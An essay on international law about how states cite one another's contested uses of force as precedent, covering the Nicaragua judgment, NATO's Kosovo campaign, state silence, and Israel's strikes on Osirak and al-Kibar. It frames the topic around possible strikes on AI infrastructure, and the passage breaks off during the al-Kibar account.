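# How States Cite One Another's Contested Uses of Force, and What It Means for Strikes on AI Infrastructure

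## How one state's use of force becomes an argument for another

When a state uses military force abroad on doubtful legal grounds, other governments may later cite that act to justify their own use of force, often in debates at the UN Security Council. Lawyers call the earlier act a precedent, though it is not a court ruling. In *The Jus Contra Bellum and the Power of Precedent*, Ruys, Corten and Hofer (2018) use the word for both what states have done and how other states reacted. Their essay introduces sixty-five case studies, from the *Caroline* incident of 1837 to the West African intervention in the Gambia in 2017.

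A use of force is contested when a substantial number of states or lawyers dispute its legality. Strikes on AI infrastructure, meaning the data centres, chips and power supply that developers need to train and run advanced AI, would very likely be contested. A government weighing such a strike on a rival would have reason to ask whether it was helping to justify attacks on its own data centres. The answer depends on how much legal support one use of force gives to a later one.

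### The ban on force and its exceptions

Jus ad bellum is the law on when one state may use force against another. It is separate from the law of armed conflict, which governs how states must fight and binds attacker and defender alike. The central rule of jus ad bellum, Article 2(4) of the 1945 United Nations Charter, prohibits members from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes.

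The Charter contains two main exceptions. Under the first, the Security Council may authorise military action once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Authorisation needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) can veto it. The Council is therefore very unlikely to authorise force against one of the five, or against a state that one of them protects.

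The other exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves a state's "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with help, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The state must immediately report its actions to the Council in a letter known as an Article 51 report. Minor clashes do not amount to armed attacks, and the response must also be necessary and proportionate, according to *Use of force*, an entry in RULAC, an online guide to the law of conflict. *The Jus ad Bellum's Regulatory Form* (Hakimi, 2018) lists consent beside these two exceptions, since a government may invite foreign forces onto its own territory.

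*The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) calls the Charter's provisions "often brief and vague", and neither the Council nor individual states have applied them uniformly. Lawyers still dispute the limits of these rules, such as whether a state may invoke self-defence against an armed group, strike before an attack comes, or intervene to stop atrocities without the Council's approval. Past cases matter most on these points because the Charter's text is so little help. A preventive strike, an attack to stop a danger that is not yet imminent, is especially hard to defend. In its leading judgment on force, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, expressed no view on whether a state may use force against an imminent attack, and a preventive strike departs even further from the wording of Article 51.

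### Why a past act counts although it binds nobody

The ban on force also exists outside the Charter, as customary international law. This is unwritten law that states make by what they generally do, in the belief that the law permits or requires it. That belief, which states show in what they say, is called opinio juris. Neither practice nor opinio juris is enough on its own to create custom.

A state's act is one item of evidence about what the law is, and it does not bind other states as a higher court's ruling binds lower courts in many national systems. The UN International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) set a fairly demanding standard for such evidence. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent. No minimum period applies, but the commission rejects "instant custom". The cases must be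 similar enough to serve as guides. Other states must know of the conduct, so a secret act of sabotage contributes nothing to the law until they find out about it. Conduct motivated by expediency alone does not create a rule. The commission looks for acceptance both by the states that acted and by those in a position to react, whose silence can count as acceptance under certain conditions.

These tests are unusually hard to apply to the ban on force, a difficulty that *Baxter's Paradox and the Customary Prohibition of the Use of Force* discusses. Refraining from war leaves little evidence. Nearly every state is also a party to the Charter, so a state that refrains may only be keeping a treaty promise, which is not evidence of custom. States also break the rule often enough for a sceptic to ask whether their practice supports it at all.

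In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice explained how violations affect a rule of customary international law. Nicaragua had sued over American support for the contras, rebels fighting its government. The United States claimed collective self-defence, the defence of another state under attack. An American reservation kept the Court from applying the UN Charter as a treaty, so the judges had to work out what customary law required.

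In paragraph 186 of the judgment, the judges held that a customary rule does not need perfect obedience, so long as states generally comply and departures are generally treated as breaches. If a state acts against a recognised rule but defends itself by citing an exception that the rule already contains, its stance serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the exception applies. For example, a government that bombs its neighbour and falsely claims self-defence still concedes that it needed that justification.

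In paragraph 207, the Court said that a state's reliance on a novel right or an unprecedented exception might, "if shared in principle by other States", tend towards a change in custom. The wording is cautious, and the judges were discussing the related principle of non-intervention, but their reasoning is about how custom changes in general. They then looked for claims of this kind and found none. American officials had given reasons for intervening in other countries that included a country's ideology and the level of its armaments, but the Court treated these as statements of policy, not as evidence of a legal right.

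Under some treaties, one party's serious breach can release another from its own obligations. But according to paragraph 178, where the same rule also exists as custom, one state's failure to apply it does not justify another in doing the same. A government therefore has no legal defence in pointing out that another state did it first, though it may still find the argument useful.

### Legal change

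Suppose state A bombs a factory in state B. No attack on A was under way or imminent, but A explains that the factory would have produced weapons for use against it within a few years. Later, state C bombs a factory in state D and gives the same explanation. A's strike could have contributed to C's in four ways, each of which can occur without the others and requires different evidence.

The law may have changed. In the proper sense, a legal precedent is a past act that counts as evidence of what the law allows. To set one, A must act publicly and claim that a state may lawfully destroy such factories before any attack is imminent, and other states must agree. C's strike would then be lawful under the resulting rule. Because the rule is general, it would equally protect B if B came to fear a factory in A.

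C's own endorsement of the claim would be weak evidence that this had happened, since C benefits from it. Endorsement by states that gain nothing from the claim, or whose own factories it would put at risk, would be better evidence. The United Nations commission considers practice that goes against a state's clear interests more likely to reflect a real belief about the law. The evidence would also be stronger if governments repeatedly accepted the same reasoning from adversaries as from friends.

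Even strong approval of A's strike might not create a rule, because states can support one strike and still think that such strikes are generally prohibited. In April 2017 the United States struck a Syrian airfield after evidence emerged that the Syrian government had again used chemical weapons. None of the accepted exceptions to the ban on using force covered the strike. Other states overwhelmingly supported it, but as Hakimi shows, they signalled that their support was specific to the facts of that case and did not indicate how they would respond to another.

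*If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, a commentary on self-defence and American wars, presents the law as much more fluid than *Nicaragua* suggests, where change sounds rare. Governments have invoked self-defence to rescue their nationals, to fight foreign militias, and to answer attacks on civilian ships, oil platforms and diplomatic buildings. The commentary concludes that the test applied in practice has shifted from whether an armed attack occurred to whether vital security interests are under threat. States kept invoking the existing exception, reading it more broadly each time, and hardly any announced a new one.

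Paragraph 186 is only partly reassuring. A state that pleads self-defence confirms that it needs a justification, but it may also be relying on a wider idea of self-defence. If other states go along with that idea, the exception grows while the rule stays formally intact. In the example, State A would probably claim self-defence rather than a new right to bomb factories, and lawyers would then argue over whether it had used the existing exception or invented a new one.

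*What Remains of Law Against War* (O'Connell 2024) rejects the premise that breaches can weaken the ban. On this view, the ban is a peremptory norm, one of a small class of fundamental rules, and rests on natural law, so it still applies in full when states ignore it. The argument is stronger on whether the ban survives than on how far its exceptions reach, and A and C would be disputing the exceptions. The drift is also incomplete. As of October 2024, RULAC still listed pre-emptive self-defence as controversial, which it would hardly be if a threat to vital interests were now enough to justify force.

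### A ready excuse

A political precedent is a past act that gives a later actor an excuse, or makes its critics look inconsistent, whatever the law may be. An act can become an excuse more easily than it can change the law. State A only has to have acted publicly, in a case that looks similar enough to a non-lawyer. State C can then cite A's act to its parliament, its allies and the Security Council without having to invent a doctrine.

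A has little control over this. Louis Henkin, an American international lawyer, observed that events in international relations "have a life of their own" and can serve as precedent beyond their original facts or justification. The remark appears in *Word Politics Verbal Strategy Among the Superpowers* (Brisk, 1972), a review of two books on law and foreign policy. Ruys and colleagues confirm that states and scholars have sometimes interpreted past incidents very differently from how the intervening state justified them at the time. So even if A's plea of self-defence leaves the law unchanged, under the reasoning in paragraph 186, C can still use the bombing as precedent.

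The other book under review, by Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband, gives a famous example. When the United States invaded the Dominican Republic in 1965, President Johnson claimed that the states of the Americas had a right to use collective force to keep another Communist government out of the hemisphere. Three years later, the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and Leonid Brezhnev defended the invasion with very similar principles. He said that no state in the Soviet bloc could leave it unilaterally and that the socialist community could impose its standards by force. Franck and Weisband called this an "echo phenomenon" and argued that the American justification had made the Soviet invasion more likely.

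Brisk doubted that the wording mattered so much and thought the damage came mainly from the invasion itself. The match between the two doctrines shows that the words were available to borrow, but the Soviet leadership had its own reasons to hold on to Czechoslovakia, and a government that has already decided to invade will use whatever argument is available. Similarly, a speech in which C quotes A proves only that C found the excuse useful. To show that A's example helped cause C's strike, one would want records of C's officials worrying about how to justify the strike until A's example turned up, or signs that C had held back in similar circumstances before. A plan reshaped to resemble A's operation would also be evidence.

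### Critics who lose standing

A's strike can reduce the criticism that C expects to face, even if C never mentions A. If A or the governments that defended it condemn C, others will ask why they did not condemn the first bombing. Some states may stay out of the matter. Franck and Weisband thought that earlier American words and deeds had "estopped" American objections over Czechoslovakia in this way, using a lawyer's term for being barred from contradicting one's own past position. A and its defenders lose credibility, but the law does not bar them from objecting, because a breach by A does not release C from its own obligations.

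C's decision whether to strike depends on the protests, sanctions and lost friends it expects to follow. A record of officials in C predicting a mild reaction because of what A had done would directly prove that A's conduct affected this expectation. Without such a record, one can check whether third states that might have punished C declined to, and gave A's conduct as the reason.

UN votes are limited evidence of how one state's use of force affects reactions to another's. In March 2022, as O'Connell recounts, 141 of the UN's 193 members voted to deplore Russia's aggression against Ukraine, while 5 voted against, 35 abstained and 12 were absent. O'Connell also quotes people in Iraq, Brazil, South Africa and elsewhere who find Western indignation hard to take seriously because of American uses of force. Their resentment is plain, but a government may abstain because it buys Russian arms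 or fuel, and the count does not show how many of the 52 states that withheld support would have voted differently had the United States never invaded Iraq. The American record also did not prevent a large majority from condemning Russia.

### An answer in kind

Reciprocity means treating another state as it has treated you or others, including by answering an attack with one of the same kind. In that case, a state that has been injured and can respond in kind attacks the first attacker or its friends. It can do so without borrowing a legal argument from the other side.

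In the example so far, C and D may have had no part in the first quarrel. If so, reciprocity cannot explain C's strike, however closely it resembles A's. In the simplest case of reciprocity, B itself bombs a factory in A. In another, B's ally C strikes A's ally D to punish A's side. Evidence of reciprocity would include the timing of the strike, a target that mirrors the first, statements that name the injury, and whether the attacks stop when A stops.

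The law treats these versions differently. If A's bombing was grave enough to be an armed attack, B may use necessary and proportionate force to defend itself. That right comes from Article 51 of the UN Charter, not from A's example. If the danger has passed and B only wants to punish A, its reply is a reprisal. The International Court of Justice has cited a UN declaration under which states must refrain from reprisals involving force. An ally may join in B's defence only if B declares itself the victim of an armed attack and asks for help. C would have no claim of self-defence against D, which has attacked nobody.

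In Brisk's account, Henkin says that states sometimes give up an immediate advantage to avoid criticism or retaliation, though the chance to gain territory or security quickly may outweigh these concerns. A can make a narrow legal claim to try to leave less for other states to adopt and for C to quote. But this would do little to reduce B's wish to retaliate, which depends on the damage to its factory.

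## Declaring an intervention unique so that others cannot cite it

The narrowest claim a government can make about its use of force is that the circumstances were unique, so the action sets no precedent for later ones. Lawyers call this a sui generis ("of its own kind") claim. NATO members made it about their bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, and several made it again in 2008, when they recognised Kosovo as an independent state.

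### The bombing of Yugoslavia

Kosovo was a mostly ethnic Albanian province of Serbia, one of the two republics still in Yugoslavia. Serbia had removed the province's autonomy by 1990. In 1998 Serbian police and the Yugoslav army were fighting an Albanian guerrilla group, the Kosovo Liberation Army, and attacking Albanian civilians. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos recount in *The Kosovo Crisis* that the Security Council adopted three resolutions that year. It imposed an arms embargo, demanded a ceasefire and warned of an "impending humanitarian catastrophe", but it did not authorise force. Russia and China stated on the record that the resolutions gave no such authority, and no other Council member objected.

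In January 1999 Yugoslav forces killed 45 people in the village of Račak. Peace talks at Rambouillet, in France, broke down when the Yugoslav delegation refused to sign the proposed agreement. NATO began bombing on 24 March. According to *A Look Back at NATO's 1999 Kosovo Campaign* (Steinke, 2015), NATO had not asked the Council for authority because it feared Russian and Chinese vetoes. The campaign lasted 78 days and ended after Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its troops from Kosovo.

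Two days after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in 1999, Russia, Belarus and India proposed a Security Council resolution condemning the campaign as a "flagrant violation" of the ban on force. The Council rejected the draft by 12 votes to 3. In June it placed Kosovo under UN administration without approving or condemning the war.

Neither of the UN Charter's exceptions to its ban on force applied. The Security Council had not authorised the intervention, Yugoslavia had not attacked another state, and NATO's members did not claim self-defence. They needed another justification but could not agree on one.

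### Factors in place of a doctrine

The day before NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, told reporters that the United States and its allies had "looked to numerous factors" (reproduced in Deeks 2013, *The Value of Kosovo as a Non-Legal Precedent*). He cited serious and widespread violations of international law, and excessive and indiscriminate force. He said Yugoslavia had broken its agreements with NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, defied Security Council resolutions, and failed to cooperate with the war crimes tribunal. He also said that a new offensive against the Kosovo Albanians looked likely, and that Serbia's actions threatened Albania, Macedonia and potentially Greece and Turkey. Rubin concluded that there were "legitimate grounds" for force, but did not call it lawful or name a rule that allowed it.

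American lawyers kept to this position when Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice that spring. They told the judges that "a number of factors" justified the allies' actions. The Court found that it lacked jurisdiction and never ruled on whether the bombing was legal.

Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, later explained the choice in a passage that Posner quotes in *The Kosovo precedent*. NATO had relied on a "unique combination" of factors without announcing a new doctrine. Matheson named four:

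- Yugoslavia's failure to comply with the Security Council's demands
- the danger of a humanitarian disaster
- the Council's inability to make a clear decision adequate to that disaster
- the serious threat that Serb actions posed to peace and security in the region

Matheson called this a pragmatic justification. It let NATO act without creating doctrines or precedents that might trouble individual members or "later haunt the Alliance if misused by others". One purpose was to hold the alliance together. Many members, including the United States, had never accepted humanitarian intervention as a legal basis for force, and a vote on doctrine might have split them. The other purpose was to limit how later governments could use the example. Deeks explains that the factors were so many and so distinct that a state planning a less popular war would find it hard to cite Kosovo as a precedent.

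Posner reads Matheson less charitably, as admitting that "we broke the law; we won't do it again" and warning others not to try it either. On this reading, the United States avoided a general exception because it would have let other countries intervene wherever they saw a humanitarian emergency, and the American veto in the Security Council would have lost much of its value.

Germany and France more explicitly rejected the use of Kosovo as a precedent. In October 1998, five months before the bombing began, the German foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, told parliament that "NATO's decision must not become a precedent". The French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, described Kosovo as an exceptional combination of circumstances that could not set a precedent.

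### The allies who claimed a right

On 24 March Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, told the Security Council that the action was legal, as "an exceptional measure to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe". The next day the defence secretary, George Robertson, told the House of Commons that the justification rested on an "accepted principle" that force was permissible in extreme circumstances, without the Council's express authorisation, when nothing else could avert an immediate catastrophe.

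Belgium went furthest. On 10 May its lawyers told the International Court of Justice that the Council's resolutions gave the intervention an unchallengeable basis, and that it was necessary to go further and develop the idea of armed humanitarian intervention. They argued that such an intervention was compatible with Article 2(4) because NATO was not attacking Yugoslavia's territorial integrity or independence. They also cited earlier interventions by India in East Pakistan, Tanzania in Uganda, Vietnam in Cambodia, and West African states in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos reply that none of those interveners had claimed a right of humanitarian intervention at the time, and that they had always offered some version of self-defence.

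The difference from the American position matters because, under *Nicaragua*, a claim to a new right can help change custom if other states share it. Britain and Belgium claimed such a right and set conditions that other governments could try to meet. The United States gave reasons but claimed no right, much as it had in the statements that the judges in *Nicaragua* set aside as mere policy.

Some of these positions shifted. By September 1999 Belgium had told the UN General Assembly that the operation was exceptional and no precedent. In a 2000 report, Robertson, by then NATO's secretary general, no longer referred to an accepted principle. He listed five considerations that together gave "a sufficient legal basis", among them the unlikelihood of a further Council resolution. Rubin's list had not mentioned the Council's paralysis. NATO never settled on one authoritative list, so a later government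 could choose the version that suited it.

### The recognition of Kosovo in 2008

Kosovo remained under UN administration until its leaders declared independence on 17 February 2008. The governments that wanted to recognise it faced a similar problem, because any region that wanted to secede might cite Kosovo as a precedent.

In the *Joint Statement on Kosovo* (2008, published by the Croatian foreign ministry), seven governments, including the American, British, French and German ones, described the plan for supervised independence as sui generis, or unique. The next day, in *U.S. Recognizes Kosovo as Independent State* (2008), the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, called Kosovo a special case because of the breakup of Yugoslavia, the history of ethnic cleansing and crimes against civilians, and the long UN administration. She said that these factors were "not found elsewhere"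 and that Kosovo "cannot be seen as a precedent for any other situation". The Council of the European Union (2008), whose members did not all intend to recognise Kosovo, reaffirmed the principles of sovereignty and territorial integrity and declared that Kosovo "constitutes a sui generis case which does not call into question these principles".

The American embassy in Georgia had two cases in mind, the breakaway Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. It asked all governments to avoid public statements that might undermine a peaceful settlement there, Civil Georgia reported in *EU, U.S. Say Kosovo Unique Case*.

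NATO partly created one of Rice's three factors, the UN's nine-year administration of Kosovo, when its bombing forced Yugoslav troops out. If long outside administration helps make a territory a special case, a state that seizes a territory and installs its own administrators can produce what looks like the same factor.

### Why other governments could cite Kosovo anyway

A government cannot control how others will use its intervention as a precedent. Goldsmith (2014) argues in *The Precedential Value of the Kosovo Non-Precedent Precedent for Crimea* that an action's value as precedent "cannot be established at the time" and depends on how later actors interpret and use it. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had just given an example: "If Kosovo is a special case then Crimea is a special case". Lavrov copied the claim of uniqueness, so his reply did not depend on the facts of the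 Kosovo case. Russia would also invoke the 1999 war and the International Court's 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo's independence in its case for annexing Crimea.

Vaughan Lowe, a British international lawyer, had predicted this in a memorandum to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee soon after the war. If NATO called Kosovo sui generis, Lowe wrote, other states would treat it as a precedent for using force in any circumstances they chose to call sui generis. Lowe thought it might be more prudent to write a new rule. A rule would at least give critics something to measure an intervention against. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos doubt that a rule would help much, because somebody would still have to decide whether its conditions were met. If each state decided for itself, states would be back to an unregulated right to use force. If the Security Council decided, a permanent member could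 still veto a finding that the conditions were met.

Listing the factors that justify an intervention is also in tension with calling it unique, because reasons justify an act only if they would carry some weight in a similar case. If massacres, refugees and a blocked Security Council carried no weight outside Kosovo, it would be hard to see why they carried any there. A longer list makes an exact match less likely, but it also gives a later government more similarities to cite.

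In August 2013, after a suspected chemical attack in Syria, President Obama's national security aides studied the Kosovo war as a possible blueprint for acting without a UN mandate, according to a *New York Times* report carried by MTV Lebanon. As with Kosovo, Russia had old ties to the government in question and was likely to veto a resolution authorizing force. A senior official said Kosovo was one of many subjects under discussion. A few weeks later, while making the public case for intervention, Obama told reporters that the Kosovo campaign had been very unpopular but "the right thing to do", according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *3 Ways Kosovo Was Not Like Syria*.

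Deeks, who teaches law at the University of Virginia and has advised the American government, explains that officials cite interventions such as Kosovo, even when their predecessors said these set no precedent, because an earlier case suggests that the administration is mindful of history and not acting recklessly. It also shows that other officials faced a similar choice and judged it reasonable. Deeks found several of the Kosovo factors in Syria, including refugee flows, a danger to neighbouring states and serious violations of international law. Other factors were missing, as there was no peace agreement and the likely coalition came from outside the region.

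American officials were now looking elsewhere for the combination of factors their government had called unique in Kosovo, which made it harder for the United States to object when others drew the same comparison. This did not strictly breach Matheson's plan, which was to stop misuse "by others". Obama did not strike in the end, so the episode does not show that Kosovo caused a second war.

When the United States struck Syria in April 2017, Deeks (2017), in *How Does the Syria Situation Stack up*, drew nine factors from what NATO governments had said about Kosovo in 1999 and checked each against the new case. Many were present, some more strongly than in Kosovo. The Kosovo conflict had displaced about 250,000 people by the time NATO acted, while by some counts the Syrian war had displaced 10.8 million. The one stark difference Deeks saw was that nineteen NATO members had decided on the Kosovo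 campaign together, while the United States struck Syria alone. NATO had never said which factors were essential, so the 1999 statements don't show whether this difference defeats the comparison.

### Whether a breach can start a new rule

Two European lawyers argued over this soon after the bombing. In *NATO, the UN and the Use of Force* (1999), Bruno Simma held that NATO had broken the Charter but that "only a thin red line" separated its action from legality. He accepted that such breaches might later harm the states that committed them, but thought governments could reduce the danger by explaining what made a decision distinctive. He considered it tolerable to break the law once for convincing reasons, but feared that doing so as a general policy would undermine the whole system of collective security. His argument is close to a scholarly defence of what Matheson said NATO had done.

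Antonio Cassese, then a judge at the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, agreed in *Ex iniuria ius oritur* (1999) that NATO's war over Kosovo was illegal, though he thought it morally justified. But he did not accept that the breach was minor, or that calling it exceptional would keep it from becoming a precedent. He argued that earlier violators of the ban on force had at least invoked Article 51 of the UN Charter, however abusively, while NATO's members had offered no justification based on the Charter. He asked what would restrain powerful states, or anyone else, next time if they found they could act this way and face no censure beyond public opinion.

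Cassese's point about Article 51 fits the reasoning in *Nicaragua*, but it can also support the opposite conclusion. NATO's members did not stretch self-defence to cover their war, so Kosovo did not widen that exception.

The title of Cassese's article, Latin for "law arises from wrong", reverses an old maxim that no right can come from a wrongful act. Cassese argued that the breach might gradually lead to a customary rule allowing force against mass atrocities, and proposed six conditions. There must be crimes against humanity that kill hundreds or thousands of people. The government concerned must be responsible for them, or be unable to stop them while refusing outside help. Disagreement among the permanent members must have blocked the Council, and peaceful means must have failed. A group of states must act, not a single dominant power with a client or an ally, and most UN members must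 support the action or at least not oppose it. The intervening states must use force only to end the atrocities, and stop once they have.

These conditions overlap heavily with the American factors. Cassese offered his conditions as the terms of a future rule, open to any group of states that met them, while Matheson offered the factors as a description of one event. Which reading is correct depends less on the lists' contents than on whether states go on to claim a right and others accept it.

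### What happened to the law

No such right emerged. Cassese first took the Security Council's 12 to 3 vote, and the absence of any call for an urgent General Assembly meeting, as signs that most states did not strongly oppose NATO. A few months later he concluded that it was premature to speak of a customary rule.

Franchini and Tzanakopoulos give good reasons to discount the vote. Slovenia, Malaysia and others complained that the draft ignored Yugoslavia's own violations, so a vote against it was not necessarily a vote for the legality of the bombing. Outside the Council the response was mostly hostile. Russia, China and India condemned the war. The Non-Aligned Movement, with 114 member states, called for an immediate end to hostilities and reaffirmed the Security Council's primary responsibility for peace. That September the 132 states of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries,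 rejected the idea of a right of humanitarian intervention. Their rejection is much better evidence than the vote because it addressed the general rule rather than one contested text. In 2005 world leaders at a UN summit confirmed that using force to stop atrocities still needed the Council's authorisation.

Franchini and Tzanakopoulos therefore treat Kosovo as a precedent against humanitarian intervention, because most states firmly refused to accept it. Steinke, writing from an American perspective on security policy, is more sympathetic to the campaign but reaches a similar conclusion, calling its effect on jus ad bellum "nominal if not negligible".

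The claims of uniqueness only partly explain why a right of humanitarian intervention failed to gain acceptance. With 132 states opposed, it would probably have failed even if all nineteen NATO members had asserted it. The disclaimers did deprive its supporters of the opinio juris of the intervening states, which was evidence they badly needed. A government can withhold that evidence by saying plainly that it asserts no right. Britain did assert one and was still doing so in January 2017, so anyone who wants to revive the argument can still cite its position.

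The war's political influence was harder to contain. Wippman (2001), in *Kosovo and the Limits of International Law*, saw the war as part of a wider loosening of legal and political constraints on force since the end of the Cold War. Even Steinke allows that it did "move the bar somewhat" towards tolerating humanitarian intervention without a UN mandate. An independent commission on Kosovo called the war "illegal but legitimate", which gave later governments a way to defend a war without claiming that it was lawful. Steinke dismisses Putin's comparison with Ukraine as disingenuous, since nobody was driving Russians out of Ukraine as Serbian forces had driven Albanians out of Kosovo. That objection is strong, but a government can still get some use out of a poor comparison, particularly with audiences that already resented the original war.

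States that call an intervention unique also imply that it will not happen again, and they have to bear that out by what they do next. Posner thinks that after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Russia and China concluded, quite rationally, that Kosovo had not been a one-off and that the United States did not take the UN's rules seriously. Posner infers this from their conduct and cites no record of their deliberations. Still, no wording NATO chose in 1999 could have stopped them from drawing that conclusion.

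## Using force without stating a legal basis

A government that fears creating a precedent can call its case unique, or it can offer no legal argument at all. The United States admitted striking a Syrian airbase in 2017 but never said which legal rule allowed it. Israel bombed a Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 and did not officially admit it for more than ten years. Most other governments said little about the legality of either attack, and lawyers still disagree about how much their silence matters.

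### What a government gains and loses by keeping quiet

The rules on custom give states a legal reason not to justify their use of force. Under *Nicaragua*, a breach can help to change the law only if the state relies on a new right or exception and other states share the claim. If the state gives no legal basis, there is no claim for others to share. The judges added that they had no authority "to ascribe to States legal views which they do not themselves advance", so nobody can properly supply the missing argument for the attacker.

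Refusing to admit an attack also lets the victim avoid retaliating. When Israel's military censor allowed the country's press to report on the 2007 raid, the leaders who had ordered it gave interviews. Chachko (2018), in *The Al-Kibar Strike*, concluded from these that international law was hardly the main motive for the silence. Israel had wanted a small, unacknowledged strike so that President Bashar al-Assad could deny having a nuclear programme and would not feel bound to hit back. Syria did not retaliate. Before the interviews, the international lawyer Christine Gray had suggested that Israel stayed silent because it did not think it had a plausible legal case. Outsiders had guessed at a legal motive when the main one was military, which is a good reason not to infer a state's legal views from its silence.

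Silence also has drawbacks. John Bellinger, a State Department legal adviser under George W. Bush, told Masters in *Legal Questions Loom Over Syria Strikes* that the United States looks lawless when it does not explain its use of force, and that it encourages other governments to follow its example. On this view, silence sets a precedent for using force without offering a justification. A state that offers none does not even concede that force needs one, as it would by falsely claiming self-defence. It also gives up the chance to describe its case narrowly, as American lawyers tried to do with their list of factors for Kosovo.

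Some states openly use force in what looks like self-defence but send no Article 51 report. In Lawfare's *A Call for Article 51 Letters*, Deeks gave three examples from about a week in 2014. Kenya had bombed Somalia, Israel had bombed Syrian military targets, and Syria had reportedly bombed the Islamic State group in western Iraq. None had written to the Security Council. Deeks guessed that the reason might be oversight, a wish not to defend the action in writing or, for Kenya and Syria, deniability. The International Court of Justice noted in *Nicaragua* that failing to report can undermine the credibility of a state's claim to have acted in self-defence.

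### When other states' silence counts as acceptance

Acquiescence is silence that the law treats as acceptance because the circumstances called for a reaction. Under the United Nations International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on custom, a failure to react over time may be evidence of opinio juris if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. According to the commission's commentary, a reaction may be called for where a practice affects the silent state's own interests or rights, usually for the worse. To be in a position to react, a state must have known of the practice, or the practice must have been so public that one can assume it knew. The state must also have had enough time and ability to respond. Even then, its inaction may have an explanation other than acceptance.

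Judges worked out most of the law on when silence counts as acceptance in territorial disputes between two countries. If a neighbour starts to govern your island and you say nothing for decades, a court may reasonably conclude that you accept its claim. A bombing in a distant country is a much harder case, since nearly two hundred states might have reacted and it is unclear which of them should have.

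Danae Azaria, who teaches international law at University College London, has written the most detailed recent work on this problem. *State Silence as Acceptance* (2024) treats acquiescence as an exception that arises only under strict conditions. It criticises Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading British lawyer who argued in 1950 that states had a "duty to protest", for ignoring how often small and weak states are bound to stay silent. A later chapter, *State Silence and the Law on the Use of Force* (2025), argues that silence about a use of force can mean acceptance only if the acting state has given a clear and consistent legal justification, and that the evidence must be stronger than usual because the ban on force is a peremptory norm.

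In a talk to European government lawyers, *State silence in international law* (2026), Azaria said that the victim state must clearly react, and that members of the Security Council and states that choose to join its debates are expected to give their views. Countries in the region may be expected to as well. Azaria does not think that every UN member is expected to answer every new claim. Such an expectation would make a rule meant to protect all states unusually easy to erode, since some state will always fail to object. Government lawyers who answered an anonymous survey by Azaria's research group disagreed about whether states outside these groups are expected to react, and some did not know. Silence is hard to treat as a considered legal position when the officials responsible aren't sure they are expected to speak.

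Other states may often not know that there is anything to answer. *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019), a study from Harvard Law School, catalogues more than 400 letters from 1945 to the end of 2018 in which states told the Security Council that they were acting in self-defence. The UN does not routinely tell its members when such a letter arrives, and most of the actions and claims that bear on jus ad bellum draw no visible response from anyone. Azaria similarly concludes that Council members can be assumed to know of a letter once it is available in the UN's online system, but that everyone else can fairly be assumed to know of it only after the UN Secretariat has published it in its record of Council practice.

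Lewis and colleagues conclude that "there is no quantum of silence that has clear doctrinal force". Only what they call qualified silence might have legal effects, and lawyers should not lightly presume it. They also found that scholars who rely on silence do so, more often than not, to support a wider right to use force. Their summary of the study, *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law*, lists cases in which writers have given silence legal significance, including Israel's raid on Entebbe airport in Uganda in 1976 and Colombia's attack on a rebel camp in Ecuador in 2008. If silence meant consent, most states would have accepted hundreds of the claims in the catalogue without reading them.

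States still take a risk by saying nothing. Azaria notes that international courts have rarely accepted political or economic excuses for failing to object. Silence also lets other governments adopt a new justification later and build support for it.

### Osirak, 1981

Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, but gave a legal argument only for the first strike. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly completed French-supplied reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin took responsibility two days later and called the raid "anticipatory self-defense at its best", as Spector and Cohen recount in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*.

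In a letter to the Security Council, Israel argued that Iraq had designed the reactor to make atomic bombs for use against Israel. It said the reactor would soon start operating, after which an attack on it would spread radioactive fallout, and that it had attacked on a Sunday so that foreign experts would be away. The letter did not mention Article 51, but Israel's representative invoked it in the debate. He later told the General Assembly that the meaning of an armed attack had to account for the speed and power of nuclear weapons.

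Israel itself estimated that Iraq would not have a nuclear device until about 1985, so the raid was a preventive strike, though many lawyers use "pre-emptive" for the same thing. Begin told an American television interviewer, "This attack will be a precedent for every future government in Israel". NATO's governments later tried hard to avoid the word "precedent" when discussing Kosovo.

Israel had made a clear claim, and other states rejected it. About forty speakers criticised Israel in the Security Council, which then unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and found that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted for the resolution and briefly suspended deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel. It said that a state's military capacity to injure or destroy another is not by itself a sufficient basis for defensive force, according to a former drafter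 of American letters to the Council writing in Just Security (*An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, 2026). In the General Assembly, 109 states supported a harsh resolution, 34 abstained, and only Israel and the United States voted against it.

The Security Council condemned Israel's strike on Osirak but imposed no sanctions, which Iraq's foreign minister attributed to American protection. The response is still some of the best evidence of what states thought the law allowed, because Israel had made a general argument and governments on both sides of the Cold War rejected it.

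### Al-Kibar, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The CIA later identified it as a nearly completed reactor that Syria had built secretly with North Korean help. Israel said nothing about the raid and barred its press from reporting on it. American officials were under orders not to discuss it. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, and then levelled what was left of the site.

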